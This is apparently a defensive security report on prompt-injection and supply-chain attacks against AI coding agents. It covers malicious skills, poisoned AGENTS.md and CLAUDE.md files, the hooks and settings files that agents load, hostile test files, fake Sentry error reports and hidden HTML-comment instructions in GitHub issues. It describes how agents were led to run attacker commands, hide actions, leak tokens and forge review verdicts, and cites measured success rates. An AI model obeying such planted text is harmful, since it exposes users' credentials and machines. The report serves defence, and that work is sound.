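The 0.52 percent is the malicious share of flagged skills, not of all skills. The sample left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare them with. Comparing a skill with its project could also miss TrojanPony's copies, which mostly work as described, so their documentation and code would probably match. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. This supports the view that most alarms are false, but a sample of 18 would usually miss attacks that affect one flagged skill in several hundred.

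### How often an alarm is right

Malicious skills are so rare that even an excellent scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches all 157 malicious skills among the 98,380 but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 4,911 false alarms, so only about 3 percent of its alarms would be right.

More generally, let p be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), which depends heavily on p. About 6 percent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct with ESET's figures, and about 28 percent with Snyk's 76 payloads among 3,984 skills, counting each payload as one skill.

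Real scanners also miss attacks. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The table shows five of these set-ups. Its last column applies the formula to 157 malicious skills out of 98,380.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Estimated share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
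| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

VirusTotal probably raises false alarms more often than its low measured rate suggests. The harmless skills used to measure that rate were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, and they had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

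VirusTotal's catch rate depends on the kind of attack. Most of the malicious skills in the test were generated to cover many types of attack. On the 703 skills that real attackers published, it caught 87.9 percent, because most of them deliver malware through a fake prerequisite. It caught 99.3 percent of the skills that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. A team that chose its scanner by the results on past campaigns would be poorly protected against an attacker who changed methods.

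False alarms matter less to a team than to a marketplace. A team that considers five new skills a month, with a scanner that flags 5 percent of harmless ones, would get a false alarm about once every four months and could investigate each one. The greater risk is that the team will trust a malicious skill because it passed a scan. One of the infected TrojanPony skills was still in a public directory when AIR investigated it, with passes from three automated security services. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that VirusTotal scanning may miss a cleverly concealed instruction.

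### A procedure for skills

A team should first decide whether it needs someone else's skill. On the marketplaces other than ClawHub, about 85 percent of skills contain no script, and a developer could often write an equivalent page of instructions. If the team wants an outside skill, a person should choose and install it, because an agent that looks for skills itself will judge them by descriptions the attacker may have written.

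The reviewer should open every file in the folder, including examples and settings, in an editor that shows comments and invisible characters. GitHub's formatted view hides comments. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills for the third part of *From Automation to Infection*, a series it began in February. It followed this in October with *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

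The most useful check is to compare the skill's documentation with what its files would make the agent do. Of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, 115 did things their documentation didn't mention, most often contacting an undisclosed network address. The reviewer should be able to explain how every address, file path and command serves the skill's purpose.

Teams can immediately reject any skill that hides actions from the user, turns off permission checks or forbids the agent from asking questions, because legitimate skills have no reason to do these things. One malicious skill in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study forbade the agent from using its tool for consulting the user. Teams should also refuse skills that bundle compiled programs, even signed ones. TrojanPony includes a genuine, signed Notepad++ updater, but when the updater runs, Windows loads an altered library file that the attackers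 placed beside it.

**Teams should refuse skills that tell the agent to fetch further instructions or that include scripts that download more code**, because the remote material can change after the review. If the material is useful, the team can save and review it, then edit the skill to use the saved copy. Prerequisites should come from the team's package proxy or the vendor's official site, never from a link in the skill. These rules would have stopped AIR's demonstration and most of the fake prerequisites on ClawHub.

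A skill may still legitimately need live data, such as the contents of an issue. As with a tool server, approving the skill doesn't make that data safe.

**Pinning a copy.** The approved files should go into a repository that the team controls, and agents should load skills only from there. The team should record the exact commit the files came from and their hashes. A pinned copy protects against a hijacked repository and later changes like those on skills.sh. It doesn't protect against malicious content that was there from the start, or against a remote page, so the first two steps have to come before it. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the approved folder.

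A reviewer should check each update, but can compare the new version with the pinned one and read only the differences. The change may be very small, as with the three lines in the PowerPoint skill, so the reviewer should also open any script that a changed line mentions. A text-only skill rarely needs an urgent update, and the team can skip new versions that offer nothing it wants.

The team should run the skill on a few realistic tasks in a disposable machine that holds only fake credentials, and record which files it reads and which addresses it contacts. The machine should use the same operating system as the developers' computers, because a Linux container, which Liu, Chen and colleagues used, would probably not reveal Windows-only malware such as TrojanPony's. After the test, the team should check whether the skill changed the agent's settings, as project-init did.

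A test that finds nothing doesn't prove a skill is safe, because the test may not have triggered the harmful behavior. Testing is most useful for skills with scripts, because the reviewer may have misunderstood the code. For a page of text, having a second person read it carefully may be a better use of the time.

A scanner run before the reviewer reads the skill can reject known malware and point out suspicious passages. It may be worth using both VirusTotal, which rarely flags a harmless skill, and a model-based scanner, which catches more attacks. The reviewer should still read any skill that passes both.

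Teams that installed skills before adopting these rules should review those skills, since a registry can't recall copies already on their machines. To detect TrojanPony, AIR recommends checking the skill folders for an unfamiliar program next to a file called libcurl.dll. A copy of RuntimeBroker.exe under C:\ProgramData is also suspicious, because the genuine one is in C:\Windows\System32. If an infected skill has run, AIR advises reinstalling the operating system and changing all important passwords and access tokens from a clean device.

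## Reviewing instruction files and settings in a repository

A team chooses its skills one at a time, but a cloned repository comes with whatever instruction files and settings its owners put in it. An agent may load these files before anyone has read them. Instruction files work only if the model follows them, but a command in a settings file can run regardless of what the model would have decided.

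### What loads when a developer opens a repository

VS Code and editors built on it read a project's tasks file, which lists commands such as the build, as soon as the developer opens the folder. Google Cloud describes a malicious tasks file that caused code hosted on GitHub to run in memory. The file was in a folder named "coding-challenge", so the intended victim may have been a job applicant. Someone submitted it to VirusTotal on March 19, and the security engines there missed it for several days. Google links the file to an attacker it was already tracking.

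When a session starts, Codex looks for instruction files from the project's top folder down to the folder the developer is working in. *What is an AGENTS.md file* explains that Codex reads at most one per folder, and uses AGENTS.override.md instead of AGENTS.md if both exist. Text from deeper folders comes later in the prompt and can override guidance from higher folders. A reviewer who reads only the top-level AGENTS.md could miss the text that takes effect. By default, the combined size limit for these files is 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words.

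Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md for guidance and .claude/settings.json for settings. The settings can define hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. The keyv worm planted hooks of this kind. The .mcp.json file lists tool servers for the agent to start.

Instruction files strongly influence models. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes a case reported by the security firm Check Point, in which one person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put penetration testing instructions into CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them in every later session. This attacker controlled the machine, but Claude Code loads a stranger's CLAUDE.md in the same way.

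Planted text can also cause an agent to change its own settings, as in the Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025. Once the agent has added a hook or a tool server, the attack no longer depends on the model.

### What the trust prompt covers

Editors and agents usually show a warning that has the developer confirm they trust a folder before its project settings are applied. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), files such as .mcp.json and .claude/settings.json trigger this warning in Claude Code, but a README doesn't. In the geopy demonstration, where a README note led agents to run a hostile script, the developer saw no warning or approval request.

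That attack works only when the agent is in a mode that approves most commands automatically. Users had to turn that mode on when the researchers tested the attack, but recent versions of Claude Code start in it. The researchers wrote the attack for one Claude model, and it worked unchanged on two newer Claude models and on GPT-5.5. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* adds that the attack needs no hooks, skills or configuration files, so a team that reviewed only those would have missed it.

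When a developer trusts a folder, that trust also covers files added later. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but a folder qualifies once the user has worked there. Instruction files that arrive in a later update to a trusted repository probably get the same trust.

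Vendors nevertheless rely on the folder-trust prompt when they decide what counts as a flaw. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an attack in which a developer clicks a link to a web page stored in the project, and the page reads files elsewhere on the disk, including SSH keys. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever Security's report because the developer would already have trusted the folder, but Anthropic accepted a report that another firm filed a day later. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on October 29.

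The vendors' position makes sense for build scripts, since trusting a project normally means being willing to run its code. It is less convincing here, because few people would expect a click on a financial report to expose their whole disk. Gal Weizman of Forever says developers can't use an agent without trusting the folder, so everyone accepts and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". He gives no figures, and a careful developer could decline and read the files first. But someone who opens several repositories a day will probably accept by habit.

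### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Check Point found that a setting hidden in .claude/settings.json could run an attacker's command as soon as Claude Code opened the project, before the developer had a chance to decline. A project's .mcp.json could also start a malicious tool server without warning. Another flaw routed the developer's session through the attacker's server, which could capture login tokens and keys. ETN reports that all of these flaws have been fixed.

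*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites two other flaws that let commands run before any trust dialog appeared: CVE-2025-65099 in Claude Code and CVE-2025-62222 in Copilot. By July 2026, Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. Each patch protects only developers who have installed it, so a team should update the agent before opening an unfamiliar repository. The run of patches also suggests that more such flaws will turn up, so a trust prompt shouldn't be the only safeguard.

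### The Rules File Backdoor and AIShellJack

The first widely discussed attack on instruction files dates from March 2025. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) showed how to hide instructions in a rules file using invisible Unicode characters that models can still read. The security firm Pillar called this the Rules File Backdoor. In the Cursor demonstration, the developer asked for a simple web page, and the agent added a script from the attacker's site without mentioning it. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it.

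This attack ran no suspicious command on the developer's machine, so an approval prompt for commands would not have helped. A reviewer could still have caught the script by reading the finished page. Karliner gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack was possible.

Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, and GitHub said users must review what Copilot suggests. On May 1, 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. Developers who read the file in a local editor won't see that warning, and it doesn't flag hostile instructions written in visible text.

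Later that year, Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured how often such instructions work. Their test framework, AIShellJack, contains 314 attack payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do after breaking in. They added the payloads to popular rules files, placed the files in matching projects, and gave ordinary coding tasks to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models. The attacks succeeded in 41 to 84 percent of cases across the editors and models.

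The instructions were visible and presented the attacker's command as a required debugging step. The researchers had removed openly hostile wording by hand, as a real attacker would. They had also set both editors to run commands without asking, so the figures measure how readily the models obeyed a rules file. A developer who checked each command would have had a chance to stop the attack.

### Poisoned build and test files

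In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same aim, sending a secret file to an outside server, and varied the user's request. They used 20 real repositories in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. For each, they combined four tasks with four phrasings of the request and three sets of skills and rules. They placed the malicious code either in the target file or in a helper script that the file called. This gave 1,920 runs, all using Codex with GPT-5.4, with the agent free to run anything.

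| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. (The abstract gives 4.5 times, but the rates in the paper work out to 5.3.) The malicious code was in a test file in both cases, so the task itself seems to matter. Installation is harder to compare because the malicious code was in a build file instead. Still, one pair of runs on the JavaScript library axios may show why the task matters. When installing, the agent noticed a suspicious install script and warned the user. When running the tests, it read the poisoned test file, treated it as part of the test setup and ran it.

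The way users phrased the request mattered much less. Very short, vague requests reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 20.5 percent, but they would not help a team because the agent also completed fewer tasks, down from 62.3 to 54.7 percent. In one example, the agent ran fewer test commands and never reached the malicious code.

**Rules telling the agent to be careful did little to stop the attacks.** Adding security rules to a set of ordinary skills raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1 to 14.8 percent, but the warning often came after the code had run. The share of successful attacks fell from 25.5 to 22.3 percent, which could be chance. The rules may have helped more with installation, where the average of the paper's figures fell from about 26 to 19 percent, but with 160 runs on each side, that could also be chance.

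Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack rate of the agents compared, 6.6 percent without added skills or rules, against 22.6 percent for Codex with GPT-5.4. But according to an appendix, Claude Code completed none of its tasks in those runs, while Codex completed 37 percent. An agent that gets less done has fewer chances to run the malicious code, so the comparison is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that Claude Code was the most resistant.

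The 84 percent figure from AIShellJack (2025) and the 45.5 percent figure from Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure different attacks, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress. AIShellJack planted instructions in rules files and measured whether the model followed them. Zhu and colleagues planted code in build and test files. That code runs whenever anyone runs the build or the tests, so it would also attack a developer working without an agent. Better resistance to planted instructions would not remove that risk. Zhu and colleagues' results mean that build and test files need the same review as settings, and that running a stranger's tests is riskier for an agent than it sounds.

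### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security reported finding a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The AGENTS.md file was in the Downloads folder, where a coding agent was working. It contained an instruction to install function-color, a malicious npm package that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's software stopped the agent from installing it.

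Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a website, probably one that attackers had compromised. Browsers commonly save files to Downloads without asking, and Forever built a page that did this as the visitor left. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says Bleeping Computer, a security news site, checked the demonstration. The demonstration shows that a website could have delivered the file, but the user might also have unpacked it from an archive, or an agent with a browser might have visited the page.

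The researchers then tested the file in an isolated virtual machine. Whatever a user asked Codex to do in the folder, it would first add a tool server to its own settings and then install the package. This happened in more than 90 percent of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would start the attacker's server. The file was 13 KB of dull engineering guidelines, and its length seems to have helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

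Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, which presented a new server address as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code switched to that address about half the time. It then sent its requests to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code within the same session.

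These rates seem to conflict with the Trajectory Labs test, in which every injection attempt against Claude Code failed. The two tests may have used different models and permission modes, and Forever wrote its file for Claude Code. Another likely reason for the difference is that the model receives an instruction file as the owner's guidance. Resistance to hostile web pages or issues may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to a hostile CLAUDE.md.

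Forever says about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. The figure may not apply to other users, and the firm sells protection against this kind of attack, but the habit is plausible because people ask agents to sort or convert files they have just downloaded. The known evidence of real harm is one blocked attack on one machine.

The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous to the vendors, who could exclude Downloads from the folders an agent trusts, or require a person to approve, outside the conversation, any change to the agent's own settings. Requiring approval would have stopped the Codex attack from spreading to later sessions.

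### A review procedure

The team should start by listing the files that need protection. Zhu and colleagues collected 480 rules files from 85 popular repositories. Of these, 234 were named AGENTS.md, 110 were named CLAUDE.md and 99 were in Cursor's formats. The rest were written for Gemini, Copilot and Windsurf. A repository may contain files for tools the team doesn't use, and these need review too if any developer might switch to them.

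| File | Kind | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md, Cursor and Copilot rules | Text | Instructions to install software, change settings, skip approval or hide something from the user |
| .claude/settings.json | Settings | Hooks, looser permissions, and any server address the team didn't choose |
| .mcp.json | Settings | Each tool server, where its program comes from and what it can reach |
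| tasks.json, in the .vscode or .cursor folder | Settings | Commands that start when the folder opens |
| Build files and test set-up files | Code | Install scripts, network requests, and calls to scripts in unrelated folders |

On GitHub, a team can name code owners to approve changes to these paths, but their approval is required only if the branch's protection rules enforce it. The list of owners also needs a code owner, or an attacker could edit the list first. The list's path patterns should match these filenames in every folder, since Codex reads instruction files below the top level. Administrators may be able to bypass the approval requirement.

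Code owners protect only what goes through a pull request. A malicious dependency can write an AGENTS.md during a build, as one did in the Codex container that NVIDIA tested, and that file may never reach GitHub. NVIDIA recommends protecting these files with endpoint security tools and watching for unexpected changes. A simpler check is to run "git status" before starting an agent, though it won't show files that Git is configured to ignore.

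The reviewer also needs to see invisible characters. An automatic check can reject any change that adds them to an instruction file. Emoji and some languages use these characters legitimately, so checking the whole repository would raise false alarms, but build instructions rarely need them. Reviewers still need to read the files, because those in AIShellJack and the Downloads case worked without hiding anything.

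Reviewers should read every change to these files, even one that looks like a correction to the style guide. Keeping instruction files short helps, because a person can read one page properly and a sudden addition of 13 KB would stand out. In a settings file, a single changed line can be enough for an attack, such as a new value for ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which decides where Claude Code sends its requests. Because a hostile rules file may affect only the code an agent writes, Karliner also recommends checking generated code for unexpected outside scripts and unusual imports.

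Settings files can also leak secrets. Check Point examined about 46,500 published packages and found 428 that accidentally included Claude Code's local settings file. About one in 13 of those files contained working npm credentials or keys for GitHub or Hugging Face. Teams should keep local settings out of both the repository and the published package.

A repository from a stranger calls for more caution, because nobody on the team has reviewed its history. The developer should clone it into a disposable environment, such as a virtual machine or cloud workspace, with no access to the home folder or company credentials. Before opening an editor or agent there, the developer should read the files in the table with a plain text viewer. Asking an agent whether the repository is safe is a poor substitute for reading them. In the geopy demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both said the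 library contained no hidden instructions.

A disposable environment confines code that runs during installation or testing, but the agent still needs to log in to its own service, and that login is what Forever's CLAUDE.md stole. It is safer to use a separate account or key with a low spending limit, and to revoke it afterwards. The developer should also avoid copying the project's settings folders back to the main machine.

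Users should not start an agent in Downloads. They can put the files they want it to work on in a new, empty folder, and setting the browser to ask where to save each file makes a silent download less likely. Anyone who finds a planted instruction file should replace the agent's login token and check its settings, including Codex's machine-wide file, ~/.codex/config.toml, for unfamiliar servers. Forever advises treating any computer that installed function-color as compromised.

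## Handling text that outsiders can send

A team can review an AGENTS.md file before any agent loads it, because the file changes only when somebody edits the repository, but nobody reviews an issue or an error report before it arrives. An attacker only has to post the text and wait for an agent with useful permissions to read it. The developer usually triggers the attack by asking the agent for ordinary help.

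### Where outsiders can write

Outsiders can write issues, pull requests and comments on a public repository. An issue can point to a PDF, an image or a website that contains hostile text, so a filter that checks only the issue may miss it.

Error reports, support tickets and server logs also contain text from outsiders, so a company with no public code may still be exposed to these attacks. The other main channels are web pages, which the attacker has to get the agent to visit, and documentation, where a hostile command looks less out of place.

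The risk depends on the agent's task as well as the channel. An agent that only labels issues has no reason to run a command it finds in one, but an agent that fixes issues is supposed to do roughly what they ask, so a hostile request can look like part of the job. Nakibly and Babo found an example in a small Discord game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features that players request. One player's request for a new command included hidden text telling the agent to make the command give that player a million points and to keep this secret during review. The attack could work without a software flaw if the agent treated the player's request as a specification.

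### The fake Sentry reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website that uses it includes a key, called a DSN, in the code it sends to every visitor, so that their browser can report crashes. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish. Anyone can copy the key and report a crash that never happened.

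In June 2026 a security firm showed what this means for coding agents, in Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attack had five steps:

1. Tenet took the public key from a website's code and used it to send Sentry a false error report.
2. The report contained a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own guidance, which recommended running a diagnostic command.
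3. A developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
4. The agent fetched the report through Sentry's tool server, which faithfully delivered what Sentry had stored.
5. The agent took the "Resolution" section as advice and ran the command, which downloaded Tenet's test package from npm and ran it with the developer's permissions.

A package proxy that delivers only approved packages would have stopped the attack at the last step, if the agent had no other way to reach npm. Vetting the tool server would not have helped. Blocking install scripts would not have helped either, because the command used npx, which runs a package's own program.

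Tenet, which calls the attack "agentjacking", reports that it found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors in controlled testing. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives Tenet's success rate as 85 percent across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

It isn't clear how controlled the tests were. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes "over 100 real-world targets", and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test code. "Controlled" may therefore mean that the package was harmless, not that the tests were confined to a laboratory. Neither The Next Web nor Hackread gives the number of attempts behind the 85 percent, so that figure is hard to compare with other results.

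The 2,388 organisations had public keys that Tenet considered open to false reports. The attack would work only at organisations that also let an agent read the reports and run commands, and nobody has published how many do.

According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string that Tenet had used, which an attacker could avoid by using different text. The unsigned blog post *Agentjacking* (2026) notes that only Tenet had described Sentry's reply at that time. Sentry's position is understandable, since its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers. Any monitoring service that accepts reports this way would have the same problem.

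### Hidden text on GitHub

Tenet showed that an attack through outside text can work, but it didn't show whether attackers use such text. Nakibly and Babo's census, from November 2026, is the best evidence on that for GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They then added about 48 million items, including comments, from a partial public archive that went back to August 2025, for a total of 142.7 million.

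The researchers looked for text in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives in full. About 3.4 percent of the items had such text, mostly notes to human editors and markers left by tools. Two language models screened these items. After discarding text that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates, the researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text meant for an AI system.

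| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for the AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A rule that agents must not fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A fake maintenance notice that asks for an access token |

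The 43 attacks amount to about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, received four. In 24 cases the attacker addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear in the project's workflow files, so those attackers had studied the project first.

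The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets such as access tokens. Another 16 attacks tried to make the agent do an unrelated task. Eleven of these came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in its own repositories to get any agent that worked on it to star and follow the account's projects. The remaining eight attacks tried to falsify the agent's verdict. In one, the attacker told a Microsoft project's sorting agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent must let it through.

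The researchers also checked the README files of the two million most popular repositories and found two attacks, each in a repository and its renamed copy. One told visiting language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user to confirm. A check of 250,000 READMEs in newly created repositories found no attacks.

Some of the 43 may have been security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several of the targeted projects pay people who report flaws. Nakibly and Babo reasonably still count them as attacks, because those services can receive real secrets. The two left out probes that were clearly labelled and couldn't do harm.

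The census count is a minimum, and the true number may be far higher. The census covers only hidden text, so it would have missed a hostile request written in plain view, including one in an issue's title. It also excludes code, commit messages, instruction files and everything outside GitHub, such as Sentry reports. The researchers found no attacks in comments, but their archive held few comments. In August 2026 it contained roughly 2 percent of the issues recorded in the full collection.

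Researchers found about 13 hostile instructions per million pages on the open web, close to the 16 per million for all AI-directed hidden text on GitHub. But the two kinds of text have different purposes, so the similar rates are little help in judging the risk of attack.

### Replaying the real attacks

Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the 43 attacks would work. They gave each one to five current models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with instructions suited to the kind of agent the attacker was targeting. The models could request tools, but the researchers recorded the requests without running them.

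Four of the models never did what the attacker wanted. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, fully or partly complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19 percent). It complied with half of the attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A team that pays to process every new issue has a good reason to choose a small, fast model, so outsiders may most often reach the kind of model that did worst in the test.

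The stronger models' resistance also kept some legitimate work from getting done. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned no answer to 16. An outsider could perhaps use this to keep an agent from processing an issue.

When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model complied. This result was nearly certain from the start, because every attack was in those comments and the researchers counted a response as compliant only if the model didn't take the same action on the cleaned copy. The result confirms that stripping hidden text defeats attacks that depend on it, but provides no evidence about visible text.

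Each model also gave only one response per item, so the results for longer attacks reflect only the first step. The projects' real instructions and safeguards may be stronger or weaker than the ones in the test.

### Hostile issues in the laboratory

Attacks written by researchers succeed much more often. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop on malicious issues, using two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The malicious requests came in several forms, including issue comments and PDFs, and got past every safeguard in 66.5 percent of cases. Nearly all the refusals came from the models, and the software around them added little protection. The GPT models were broadly vulnerable, while Sonnet was more likely to block actions with serious consequences.

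Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an analysis of the benchmark, reports 2,776 successes in 4,176 runs, or 66.5 percent. That rate is less general than the large number of runs makes it look, because all the issues were variants of six originals from two Python projects and every run used the same request from the developer.

Other tests give lower figures. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used 30 cases with instructions planted in material such as emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 23.3 percent of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 percent against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also did less useful work (a utility score of 36.7 percent, compared with 70.0 percent for Codex), which may partly explain its lower attack rate.

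GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies, so the model alone doesn't explain the gap. In IssueTrojanBench, the hostile request came with the issue the agent was working on, and some requests involved normal development work such as installing a dependency. Models may be less likely to refuse those than an unrelated order in an email. If so, resistance to obvious injections won't protect a team much when its agents implement strangers' requests.

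### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed to get around a known defence. A defence that stops most of a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an adaptive one. Choi and colleagues, for example, used forged data to get past defences built to stop planted instructions. They also got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run an attacker's command by posting comments on an issue.

Some attackers on GitHub already adapt their text. One filed the same request twice, disguising the characters the second time to get past a filter. Attackers who named an agent's real tools had tailored their text to a single target.

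An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

This affects how much a team can rely on the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code. With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The real rate may well be lower, and repeated attempts on one agent are rarely independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. But a determined attacker would write new attacks that the test didn't include.

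### Why attacks can be rare and still work

The laboratory rates measure how likely an attack is to work once an agent has read it, while the GitHub census measures the share of posted items that contain an attack. Both can be accurate, because attacks can be rare on GitHub and still be likely to work on an agent that reads them.

At the average rate, hidden text on GitHub poses a small risk to most teams. With one attack per 3.3 million items, a team whose agents read 1,000 public items a month would have about a 0.4 percent chance of encountering an attack in a year. But the average doesn't apply to projects that attackers have singled out, such as Gemini CLI, which received four attacks between March and August.

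Attackers may also have better options than posting hostile issues. A hijacked npm release can reach everyone who installs the package, while a hostile issue reaches only the agents that happen to read it, and those agents may have no secrets to steal. The issue also stays public under the attacker's account name. These are guesses, since the census records only what people posted, not what they decided against posting.

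The low rate might not last, because posting a hostile issue takes almost no effort. So far there is no sign of a rise. The monthly counts from June to September were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and the June figure includes the eleven bait issues from one account. Hidden text directed at AI as a whole, however, grew from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because more projects used it to coordinate their own agents. Attackers could imitate these coordination messages. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 messages that recorded things like an approval or a skipped check, but they found no attack that copied a project's real format.

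### A procedure for outside text

Each of the usual measures stops some of these attacks and misses others. The last column covers an issue that openly suggests a fix that works but leaves a security flaw. Researchers have shown that such issues can lead agents to write vulnerable patches.

| Measure | Hidden instruction in an issue | Fake Sentry report | Visible suggestion of a flawed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
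| Strip text that people can't see | Removes it | No help | No help |
| Label where text came from | May help | May help | May help |
| Remove powerful tools while the agent reads | Prevents harm at that stage | Prevents harm at that stage | No help |
| Require approval for commands that come from the text | Stops commands if the person checks properly | Stops commands if the person checks properly | No help |
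| Review the finished code | Catches changes to the code | Little help, because the command has already run | Best chance of catching it |

The program that fetches an issue should remove text that people cannot see, such as HTML comments and invisible characters, before the model receives it. For web pages, it should also remove text that the page's styling hides or shrinks to an unreadable size. As with instruction files, it will need exceptions for invisible characters that some languages and emoji use. The agent must also have no way to fetch the raw version itself, since it could otherwise bring the hidden text back with an ordinary shell command.

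Removing all hidden text would break projects that use it to coordinate their agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, removing hidden text from outsiders while keeping it from members and the project's own bots. GitHub copies a project's template into every new issue, so when an outsider opens one, the template text appears under their name. The filter should therefore compare hidden text with the real template before removing it. GitHub can also report a member with private membership as an ordinary contributor, but a list of trusted accounts avoids that problem.

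A filter that searches for suspicious wording is a poor substitute. The researchers searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After they removed output from AI review tools and text by repository owners, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. A language model is better at finding candidates, but a person still has to check them. Reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second screening model had labelled as attacks.

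Each piece of outside text should reach the model with a label showing who wrote it and where. The program should take the label from the service's own records, keep it outside the text, and remove anything in the text that imitates it. Nakibly and Babo protected their own screening models in this way. Labels alone are weak, however. The Next Web reports that agents in Tenet's tests ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Labels may be more useful to the person who approves a command or later traces where it came from.

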